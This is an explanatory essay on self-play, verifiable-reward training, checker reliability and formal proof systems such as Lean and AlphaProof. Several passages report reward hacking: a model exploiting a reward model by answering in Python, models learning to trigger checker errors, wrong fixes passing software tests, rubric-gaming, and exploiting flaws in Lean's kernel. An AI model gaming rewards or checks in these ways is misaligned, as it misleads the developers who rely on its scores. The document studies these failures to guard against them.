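In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning to play games makes a language model better at anything else. One model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker (a three-card poker game) and a simple negotiation game. All three are zero-sum, so whatever one player wins, the other loses.

After 400 steps of self-play training, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests, mostly in maths and science, rose from 34.0 to 44.5, even though the training contained no problems from those subjects. Self-play on Kuhn Poker alone raised the average to 43.4. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a much larger model raised it to 39.7.

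Liu and colleagues argue that games teach habits of reasoning that carry over to other tasks. They used another language model to label the kinds of reasoning in game transcripts and maths solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of game transcripts and 71 per cent of maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of the transcripts but only 28 per cent of the solutions, which makes sense, since fewer maths problems call for them.

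Much of the gain probably came from drawing out abilities the base model already had, since three-card poker involves very little mathematics. Models with more previous training gained far less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to follow instructions, improved by 2.0 points, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason at length improved by 1.4.

The model's test scores kept rising for longer in self-play, where its opponent matched its skill, than against a fixed opponent. In self-play, it won about half of its games throughout. Against the fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from zero to 62.5 per cent, but its test scores levelled off once it had found weaknesses to exploit.

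Playing both sides also made wins harder to compare. The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so winning as that player is weaker evidence of good play. SPIRAL therefore compares each result with the average for that game and role. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average score fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

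### Tasks that no program can check

Self-play is harder to set up for essays and conversation. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that without a measure of success, a proposer can't measure how difficult its tasks are for the solver, so they may swing between trivial and impossible.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, instead score each response with a separate reward model trained on preferences between answers. A single 3-billion-parameter Llama model plays both a Challenger, which writes instructions, and a Solver, which follows them. The Solver is trained to raise the score and the Challenger to lower it. To stop the Challenger from writing nonsense, the original version of the Llama model also rates each exchange from 0 to 7 for clarity and helpfulness, and this rating is added to both players' rewards.

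On a test of instruction following, the model trained by self-play beat the original model in 40.6 per cent of comparisons. Ties were possible, so a model compared with itself would win about a third of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions achieved 40.9 per cent. Self-play after that training raised the figure to 43.1 per cent but made the model worse at one set of typical chatbot requests. A later version of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* also reports improvements in maths and coding.

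The method needs no new instructions or answers from people, but its quality depends on the reward model that scores the Solver's answers. With a different reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, even when that was plainly unhelpful. Kuba and colleagues accept that the reward model limits how good the Solver can become. Human preferences still shape every score through the data used to train the reward model.

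### Why the tasks become repetitive

A common reason for self-play to stall is that a proposer can write near-copies of the same problem for as long as they earn a reward, whereas a chess player who keeps repeating a losing line keeps losing. *R-Diverse* (2026) traces the early decline of R-Zero, which grades by majority vote, to questions that look varied but increasingly require the same skills. Its method compares tasks by the skills they require and discourages repetition both within and across rounds. With these changes, the solver improved in all five rounds tested. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also found that R-Zero's proposer stagnates early, around when the solver's gains level off.

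A model that generates its own training tasks can produce repetitive ones even when the tasks are checked automatically. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model inserts bugs into real software and then learns to repair them. When researchers simply asked it for bugs, it made superficial one-line changes, and it learned little from repairing them. Better instructions produced more varied bugs, and throughout training the full method outperformed a baseline trained on human data. The model also did better when it kept creating new bugs than when it practised on a collection from earlier rounds.

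Badly chosen rewards can make repetition worse. In one of CompassPlay's experiments, the proposer saw a theorem and received a higher reward for writing new ones that would train the solver in a similar way. After 75 rounds, 96 per cent of the eligible theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced the copying.

LURE avoids much of the problem by giving the proposer less freedom. Ready-made programs generate questions about family relationships, instructions with checkable requirements, and logic puzzles. The proposer only chooses their difficulty, and it loses reward when too many tasks in a round have the same basic form. In the family-relationship environment, the first tasks were too hard, so the proposer made them easier until the solver succeeded about half the time. Without the penalty for repetition, the average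 score across the three environments fell from 48.0 to 42.4.

LURE's curriculum greatly improved one skill but did little for reasoning in general. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success on family-relationship questions from 25.0 to 65.8 per cent, compared with 43.3 per cent for reinforcement learning on a curated set of tasks. Success on logic puzzles rose only from 11.6 to 16.9 per cent, and instruction following got slightly worse. On nine tests outside the training environments, the average rose from 34.1 to 34.7. Like the models that gained little from SPIRAL, this one had already been through post-training, which may have left fewer general abilities for self-play to draw out.

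### Learning to set tasks by acting

Self-play comes closest to matching human-written tasks in long, practical work in *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026). The paper trains models to act in three simulated environments: a household, a science laboratory, and AppWorld, a collection of apps for tasks such as managing to-do lists and shared expenses. A proposer cannot easily tell from a description of these environments which tasks are possible. AppWorld's designers spent five months producing its data.

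Explorer-Zero's proposer explores the environment, states a goal and carries it out, and the system records what changed. A solver then starts from the same point and succeeds if it brings about matching changes. Because the proposer has already completed the task, it is guaranteed to be possible, and the recorded changes provide an automatic check without a human-written test.

The proposer also marks intermediate steps that earn partial rewards. If the goal is to record a shared dinner bill and add a payment reminder, a solver that only records the bill gets part of the reward. By the end of training in AppWorld, 22 per cent of attempts earned no reward, compared with 39 per cent without partial rewards. The proposer's reward for difficulty has the same shape as LURE's, peaking at a success rate of one half. The proposer also gets small bonuses for marking steps and for using varied actions.

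| Success rate, per cent | Before training | Self-play | Human tasks | Self-play, then human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, 4 billion parameters | 17.1 | 85.1 | 95.7 | 98.6 |
| Science laboratory, 4 billion parameters | 7.0 | 42.9 | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| AppWorld, 30 billion parameters | 25.2 | 59.7 | 62.7 | 69.2 |

The solver did much better when the proposer could act in the environment. It scored only 29.5 per cent when the proposer had to write AppWorld tasks from a description alone. Letting the proposer act raised this to 45.8 per cent, and adding the intermediate steps raised it to 59.7 per cent.

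Training on human tasks still worked better than training on self-made ones in all three environments, and combining the two worked best. Some of the combination's advantage may come from extra practice, because it included 200 steps of self-play before training on human tasks began. Even so, the results suggest that developers can get most of the improvement from self-play and save expensive human tasks for the end.

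### Which human contributions self-play removes

Of the four things that people supply in AI training, self-play mainly replaces the tasks, though often within games or environments that people built.

| System | Prior knowledge | Tasks | Verdicts | Design of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | None | Games against itself | Rules of the game | People |
| SPIRAL | Human text | Games against itself | Rules of the game | People |
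| Language Self-Play | Human text | Model | Reward model and the original model | People |
| LURE | Human text | Human-written generators, model sets difficulty | Program | People |
| Explorer-Zero | Human text | Model, by acting in human-built environments | Comparison with recorded changes | People |

Absolute Zero also does without human verdicts, because Python checks the answers. Language Self-Play has no such check, so its verdicts come from a model that has learned human preferences, and they include that model's mistakes. In every case, people decide what counts as success, and much of the recent progress came from researchers finding and correcting a flaw in the proposer's reward.

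Only AlphaZero started without prior knowledge. Two players who move at random will still finish a game of chess, and sometimes one of them wins, so even an untrained network gets useful results to learn from. A language model with random weights would almost never write a valid program, so a checker would have almost nothing to reward. All these language systems therefore start from a base model trained on human text.

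## What do models learn from automatically checked answers?

Models that practise on automatically checked problems learn to solve them much more reliably, without seeing a worked solution. Researchers disagree about whether models also learn to solve problems that were out of their reach before. Recent experiments suggest they can, mostly by combining skills they already have, but only if the problems are neither too easy nor too hard. The method also needs many tasks and accurate checkers, and people still provide much of both.

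### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason

The best-known demonstration of verifiable rewards is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company took a base model and skipped the usual stage of imitating good responses. The model went straight to practising on maths, coding and logic problems, with a simple reward:

reward = accuracy + format

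The accuracy part of the reward depends on whether the final answer matches the known one, or whether a program passes its tests. The format part depends on whether the model puts its reasoning between the required markers. The two parts have equal weight, and neither depends on how the model reasons. DeepSeek chose not to use a learned reward model for these problems because it had found that models learn to exploit such reward models in long training runs.

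For each question, the model writes a group of 16 answers, and the training algorithm compares every answer's reward r with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's advantage:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group has eight answers, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1 each while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

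| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

A rare success therefore has a large effect. When all the answers get the same reward, each reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them. Two further rules keep training stable. Clipping stops the update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set fraction, and a small penalty helps keep the model close to a recent copy of itself.

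DeepSeek trained the model on about 5.3 million answers, in 10,400 updates of 512 answers each. On AIME 2024, a US competition for strong high-school mathematicians, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 per cent. Both of these later scores are well above the average human competitor's. The model also learned to write for longer before answering, check its work and try other approaches, although nobody gave it examples of this for the training run.

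The reward did not measure readability, and the model's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and general questions. For the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but people preferred the result.

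### New ability, or more reliable use of old ability?

A model that goes from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent has clearly improved, but it may only be giving more often the answers that it used to give occasionally. To tell the difference, researchers let a model try each problem many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

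Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 2 per cent of attempts. Its pass@1 is then 2 per cent, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 99 per cent. If training raises the success rate to 80 per cent on five of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other five, pass@1 rises to 40 per cent, which makes the model far more useful to anyone who wants one answer. But pass@256 falls to 50 per cent, because the model can no longer solve half the problems.

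In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models solved more maths, coding and visual problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up and overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

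Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 hard school-maths problems and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. The base model also already gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, did raise success at every k they tested.

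In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on a maths test called MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards carry no information about maths, so the model must already have had the ability. The researchers trace part of the effect to clipping, which limits how far an update can push a token's probability up or down. If the limit is a 20 per cent change, a token with a probability of 0.05 can only rise to 0.06, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does most. This model often reasoned by writing computer code, which happened to work well, and the share of answers using code rose from 65 to over 90 per cent.

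The same method often failed on Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two other families of models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest word for word more than half the time, while a Llama model could do so less than 4 per cent of the time. On fresh problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Memorisation may not fully explain the results, since *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that random rewards can help even on uncontaminated tests. Either way, a higher score on an old test is poor evidence that a model has learned something new.

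### When training does add ability

NVIDIA researchers replied to Yue and colleagues with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They reported that much longer training on more varied tasks let a small model solve problems it had failed on every attempt before the training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), another NVIDIA report on this approach, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 tasks for about 16,000 hours of processor time. The drift penalty compared the model with an older copy of itself, and the researchers switched to a more recent copy whenever progress stalled. Single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in maths, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 in logic puzzles. However, the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and single-attempt scores can't show whether the later training added new ability.

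All these experiments are hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly what a commercial base model has already learned. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining very small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories that took 2 to 10 steps to solve. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems of that length but didn't raise pass@128. When the models practised on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which they could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose, even on problems of 15 to 20 steps. Practice on problems that were far too hard didn't bring the same gains. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the improvement.

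This explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly tested the kinds of maths and coding problems that are common in the pretraining text, and a base model can already solve most of these if it tries often enough. Reinforcement learning can add more on problems that require longer combinations of familiar steps. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise finds that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills, provided it has learned the individual skills first.

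A model can also gain new abilities while its pass@256 falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem solved once in eight attempts is almost certain to be solved in 256, so further practice on it can't raise pass@256 but can narrow the range of approaches the model tries. In their experiment, training for 20 passes through the data instead of 5 raised pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solved.

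When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This requires an update that penalises wrong answers even when there is no right one for comparison, because the group-relative rule would not change the model on these problems. But a base model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its true success rate is 0.1 per cent, it will fail all 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time. Some of the apparently new abilities may therefore be ones the base model already had but very rarely showed.

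Models gain more from reinforcement learning when they also get a little outside help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified the problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. They had a teacher model write solutions to 20 of these, briefly trained the model to imitate them and then returned to reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Partial credit can also help. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models that had failed completely on some families of problems mastered them after training that first rewarded partial progress and later only full solutions.

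Studies of the models' internals have given mixed results on this question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were nearly inactive early in training and clearly active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. The two studies looked at different things, and a newly active feature does not necessarily mean that the model has learned a new skill.

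The loss of rare solutions is at least partly avoidable. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that, under standard training, the base model again caught up when both models had many attempts per problem, but a modified training method let the model solve 6.3 per cent more problems while forgetting only 2.8 per cent. Together, the experiments suggest that checked answers mostly make existing skills reliable and can extend them to longer and harder combinations, but that a model that never succeeds needs partial credit or outside help. Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, so it doesn't show how far the largest training runs can go.

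### Do the gains carry over to other skills?

Some gains on untrained subjects come from changes in how a model writes its answers. In one example from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), a base model and its trained successor both got a science question right. The base model wrote its answer in a sentence, while the trained one put the letter of its answer in a box, as it had learned to do in maths. A scoring program that looked only for the box marked the base model wrong.

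Lyu rescored the answers of four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice tests outside maths. The average gain was 22.5 points with standard scoring programs but 4.0 with a program that recognised answers in either form, so formatting accounted for 82 per cent of the apparent gain. When other language models read the answers instead, formatting accounted for 77 per cent. It accounted for almost none of the gain in one 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training method.

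Transfer seems to require some exposure to the new subject in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues tested whether their small models could apply arithmetic learned in one kind of story, such as animals in a zoo, to another, such as teachers in a school. Although half of the reinforcement learning took place in the new setting, the models failed if that setting had made up 0.1 per cent or less of the pretraining examples. With 1 per cent, they could solve even the longest problems. Human text covers almost every subject, which may be one reason why reinforcement learning on real language models transfers to new subjects.

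How well a skill transfers also depends on how different the new problem is. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the other. After training on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4 per cent of problems made from three parts, compared with 40.3 per cent after ordinary training. The models in *RL Grokking Recipe* also did well on new combinations of what they had learned, but kept failing on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

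### What happens when the checker is wrong?

Checkers make mistakes, and these matter more as problems get harder. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and also 1 per cent of wrong ones. If the model succeeds with probability p, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

p / (p + 0.01 × (1 − p))

When 5 per cent of a model's answers are correct, 84 per cent of the answers the checker accepts are correct, but that share falls to 9 per cent when only 0.1 per cent of the model's answers are correct. To bring it back to 84 per cent, the checker would have to accept no more than about one in every 5,000 wrong answers. A developer who keeps moving to harder problems therefore needs increasingly accurate checkers.

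If the model simply imitated the accepted answers, it would mostly learn mistakes at that point. Reinforcement learning copes better when the errors are random. In the example, a right answer always earns 1, while a given wrong answer earns only 0.01 on average, so right answers still gain over many updates. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe the strength of the remaining signal as

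J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

If the errors are random, the model should learn more slowly as J falls and stop learning when J reaches zero. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, so J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when rewards were reversed on only 30 per cent of questions, so the formula does not predict every case.

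A checker's errors do much more damage when the model can learn to cause them. When researchers made a checker accept wrong answers that contained the word "python", the model's true success rate ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct checker. Such errors can start out rare and become common, because each reward for a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give another like it.

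Programs that compare maths answers rarely accept a wrong one, but they reject between 7 and 14 per cent of correct ones, often because of notation. On general science questions they reject between 42 and 65 per cent. Software tests are more likely to let mistakes through. On a sample of real repair tasks from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker found a fix that was known to be wrong but passed the tests in 28.5 per cent of cases. Language models make still less reliable checkers: one accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers on MATH-500. (A proof checker avoids most of these errors, but a formal statement may still fail to express the intended problem.)

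A checker can also become less accurate as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that worked without known answers and caught 68 per cent of a weaker model's mistakes but only 17 per cent of a stronger one's. Better models make more convincing mistakes, so a developer can't assume that a checker will stay as accurate as it was at the start of training.

### Who writes the tasks and tests?

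*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that automatic scoring still requires people if every new task needs a new answer or test. Of the 136,000 tasks in *Scaling Up RL*, about two-thirds came from maths competitions (40,000), programming competitions (24,000) and existing collections of science problems (25,000). Programs generated 37,000 logic puzzles, and the remaining 10,000 tasks were machine-written instructions.

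Competition problems suit models that answer questions, but training a model to do office work or repair software takes an environment, which contains the task, the files and programs the model can use, and a grader for the result. A market has developed to supply these environments. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. They spend tens of billions on computing, and by some guesses about a fifth of that computing goes into generating data. At the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees gave, a billion dollars buys between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

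Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a commentary on the models of 2025, reports that laboratories pay thousands to millions of dollars for training data that closely resembles popular benchmarks. A sudden rise in a benchmark score may therefore come from training on this data as well as from more general improvement.

A shortage of experts limits how quickly companies can turn money into good environments. Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment company Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems to design tasks that teach models to resist such attacks, and that the supply of these specialists is limited. Recordings of experts at work could be a substitute, but they are usually too unstructured for current training methods. McIntyre thinks the bottleneck could ease eventually, but companies trying to expand too quickly will "just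 produce slop".

Reusing work that people have already done can reduce the need for experts. Mechanize, a start-up founded in 2025 to build training environments, has proposed having models recreate existing software. The original program can serve as the test, since a good copy should behave the same way. This could supply many programming tasks, but it doesn't work for jobs whose results nobody has recorded in a checkable form.

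Models can already do part of the work of building environments. Systems such as Absolute Zero write their own coding tasks, and the method in *Composition-RL* makes new problems from old ones. Writing reliable tests is harder. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 61.9 per cent of the tests that a language model wrote to repair faulty graders were defective and rejected the correct solution. When an automated process ran each proposed repair to see whether it worked, it fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for a total of $3.60. Models are therefore most useful for building environments where another program can check their work, which were already the easiest to build.

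### Can written scoring guides replace an answer key?

Most tasks have no single correct answer, so developers have begun to use scoring guides, often called rubrics. A rubric for a medical question might give three points for telling the patient to seek urgent care and one for asking about allergies. A language model checks the response against each item, and the total becomes the reward. Answering several narrow questions is easier for the model than giving the whole response a fair mark out of ten.

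People can write the guides, but models increasingly do. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes some methods that derive a guide from an expert's answer and others that compare a preferred response with a rejected one and write down what makes the preferred one better. A few methods train the model that writes the guides alongside the model that follows them. Expert material still helps. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, models trained with guides based on reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, compared with 32.0 for models trained with guides written without such answers.

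Scoring guides bring back the problem of unreliable judges. In a medical experiment, a weak judge gave credit for 10.3 per cent of the items that responses had failed to satisfy. As training went on, the share of newly credited items that didn't deserve it grew from 39 to 65 per cent. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. Yet when other judges compared whole responses without the guide, they still preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent of prompts. The trained model had learned to satisfy the listed items at the expense of qualities that the guide left out, and a more accurate judge cannot correct for a missing item.

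## What does a formal proof checker make possible?

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from stated rules. It needs no answer key, so a model can practise on problems nobody has solved. The checker's results stay reliable as the problems get harder. Most AI systems that learn from a proof checker use Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs.

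### What Lean checks

If "P and Q" is true, then "Q and P" is true as well, whatever statements P and Q stand for. In Lean, this theorem and its proof take two lines:

```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The top line states the theorem and the bottom line proves it. Lean treats a proof of "P and Q" as a pair containing a proof of P (hp) and a proof of Q (hq). The bottom line is a function that takes such a pair and reverses it. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, confirms that the result is a proof of Q followed by a proof of P. If the line ended in ⟨hp, hq⟩, the kernel would reject it, because hp proves P where the theorem needs a proof of Q.

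The kernel checks even a long proof one small step at a time, without needing an overview of the argument, so it works just as well on a proof that no person could follow. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, later proofs can build on it. By October 2026, Mathlib, Lean's shared library of checked mathematics, had grown to 2.5 million lines.

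A formal proof checker's reliability matters most when a model rarely succeeds. In that case, even if a checker accepts only 1 per cent of wrong answers, most of the answers it accepts can be wrong. With a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, a developer can move to harder problems without building a better checker.

Lean is not perfect, because its kernel is a program and can contain mistakes. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws in it, and his team published two reports on kernel errors that August. A model in training could learn to exploit such a flaw, since a false proof that passes earns the same reward as a real one. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check a proof with several separate programs. Claude wrote one of them, under close human supervision,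 and proved that this kernel cannot accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is free of contradictions.

### How AlphaProof learns

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applies AlphaZero's combination of search and learning to proofs in Lean.

The system searches for proofs using tactics, short commands that change the goals, which are the statements still to be proved. For instance, a good tactic for showing that there is a prime larger than n defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. No number from 2 to n divides n! + 1, so p is larger than n. A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the current goals, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps the proof still needs. The search tries the suggested tactics, and Lean returns the new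 goals after each one.

Every tactic costs one point, so shorter proofs score higher. Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need a proof, and AlphaProof then counts only the longest part. If one part needs three more steps and the other five, the score is −5 rather than −8, which encourages the system to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty. When the search compares tactics, it converts the estimated number of remaining steps, T, into the value

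γ^(T − 1)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A goal that is one step from completion has a value of 1. If γ were 0.9, a goal five steps away would have a value of 0.66.

A theorem prover needs a large supply of different statements to prove, whereas a chess program always starts from the same position. DeepMind collected about 1 million problems in ordinary language and translated them into Lean with a version of its Gemini model, trained on about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. To get more training examples, the researchers had the model translate problems that already had a correct Lean version, then trained it on the translations that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to that version. The model wrote several translations of each problem and eventually produced about 80 million formal problems.

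Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students, the translator got 60 per cent right at the first attempt, but only a third of those in combinatorics. These errors did little harm to training, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

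Before the main training, the network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then to imitate steps from human proofs in Mathlib. It then tried to prove or disprove the translated problems. The system prioritized problems that were new or that it solved only some of the time, and it searched for longer on those it kept failing to solve. The network learned from the successful proofs and disproofs to suggest better tactics and to estimate the remaining steps more accurately. Failed attempts were not used in the updates, unlike in the group-relative method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Human proofs still made up a tenth of every training batch.

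For each of the hardest problems, Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of AlphaProof then trains further on these variants and the original problem, with Lean checking every proof.

Silver and Sutton write that AlphaProof began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. Hubert and colleagues, who include Silver, instead report about 300,000 steps from human proofs, which would fit 100,000 proofs of three steps each. The 100 million figure is also plausible, since AlphaProof had 80 million problems and solved many of them more than once, but it left some unsolved and the paper gives no total for the proofs it generated. Comparing the numbers of human and generated proofs also leaves out much of what people contributed, including the million original problems and the text and code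 used in the network's first stage of training.

### AlphaProof's results and their cost

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. DeepMind describes this as the first medal-level result by an AI system.

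People and a language model did part of the work. Experts translated the five problems into Lean by hand, and their first attempts at one combinatorics problem failed for a day. Four of the problems required contestants to find an answer before proving it, so Gemini guessed 500 answers to each. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99 per cent of the wrong guesses for one problem and 98 per cent for another, but only 7 per cent for the hardest.

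The human contestants had nine hours in total, while AlphaProof took two to three days for each problem it solved. Its main training took about 80,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), and translating the problems took another 100,000. It also needs a lot of computation to get the best results on new problems. Hubert and colleagues tested it on past IMO problems, again without geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

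| Computation per problem | IMO problems solved, per cent | Putnam problems solved, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 chip-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 chip-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 chip-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 chip-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Between the top and bottom rows, each tenfold increase in computation added roughly five percentage points. Even with the largest budget, AlphaProof solved only 20 per cent of the combinatorics problems, compared with over 70 per cent in algebra and number theory.

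### Self-play with verified programs

A checker can also verify software, if someone first writes a specification that states precisely which inputs a program must accept and what its output must satisfy. A proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas tests cover only some of them. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) combined this kind of proof with self-play, using Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs.

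Their system starts with 274 specifications derived from human-written problems. The solver, a coding model with 3 billion parameters, makes ten attempts at each, writing a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Verus checks the attempts, and the solver trains to imitate those that pass. A proposer then sees a sample of specifications, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible by how often the solver succeeded, and writes new ones of a requested difficulty. The solver doesn't learn from rejected attempts because Verus sometimes fails to confirm a correct program, and penalizing the solver in those cases would discourage it from writing correct programs.

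After this training, the solver succeeded on 25.3 per cent of the problems in MBPP, a separate test, with one attempt at each. A model that practised only on the original 274 specifications managed 11.0 per cent. On a second test, HumanEval, the figures were 16.2 and 11.0 per cent. Nearly all the benefit of the extra problems on MBPP depended on using the checker to keep wrong attempts out of the training data. When Wilf and colleagues trained the solver on all its attempts, right or wrong, its MBPP score fell to 11.3 per cent.

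The solver also improved when the proposer wrote more problems. With 32,000 specifications per round instead of 4,000, its success rate on the original set rose from 59.5 to 74.3 per cent. In this comparison, the solver was trained and tested on the same problems, although it never saw human solutions. Control over difficulty mattered less, as in other self-play experiments. The solver succeeded on 55 per cent of attempts at specifications meant to be easy and 36 per cent at those meant to be hard, and removing the difficulty labels lowered the average score by only about 6 per cent.

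### How much of the mathematics of 2026 was formal?

By late 2026, AI was producing a lot of new mathematics, much of it without a formal proof. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, examined the release in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his Xena blog. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem posed in 1960, but its Lean code covers only one corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result.

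Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formal versions were finished. This suggests that the model mostly worked out its proofs in ordinary mathematical language and the Lean code came afterwards. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

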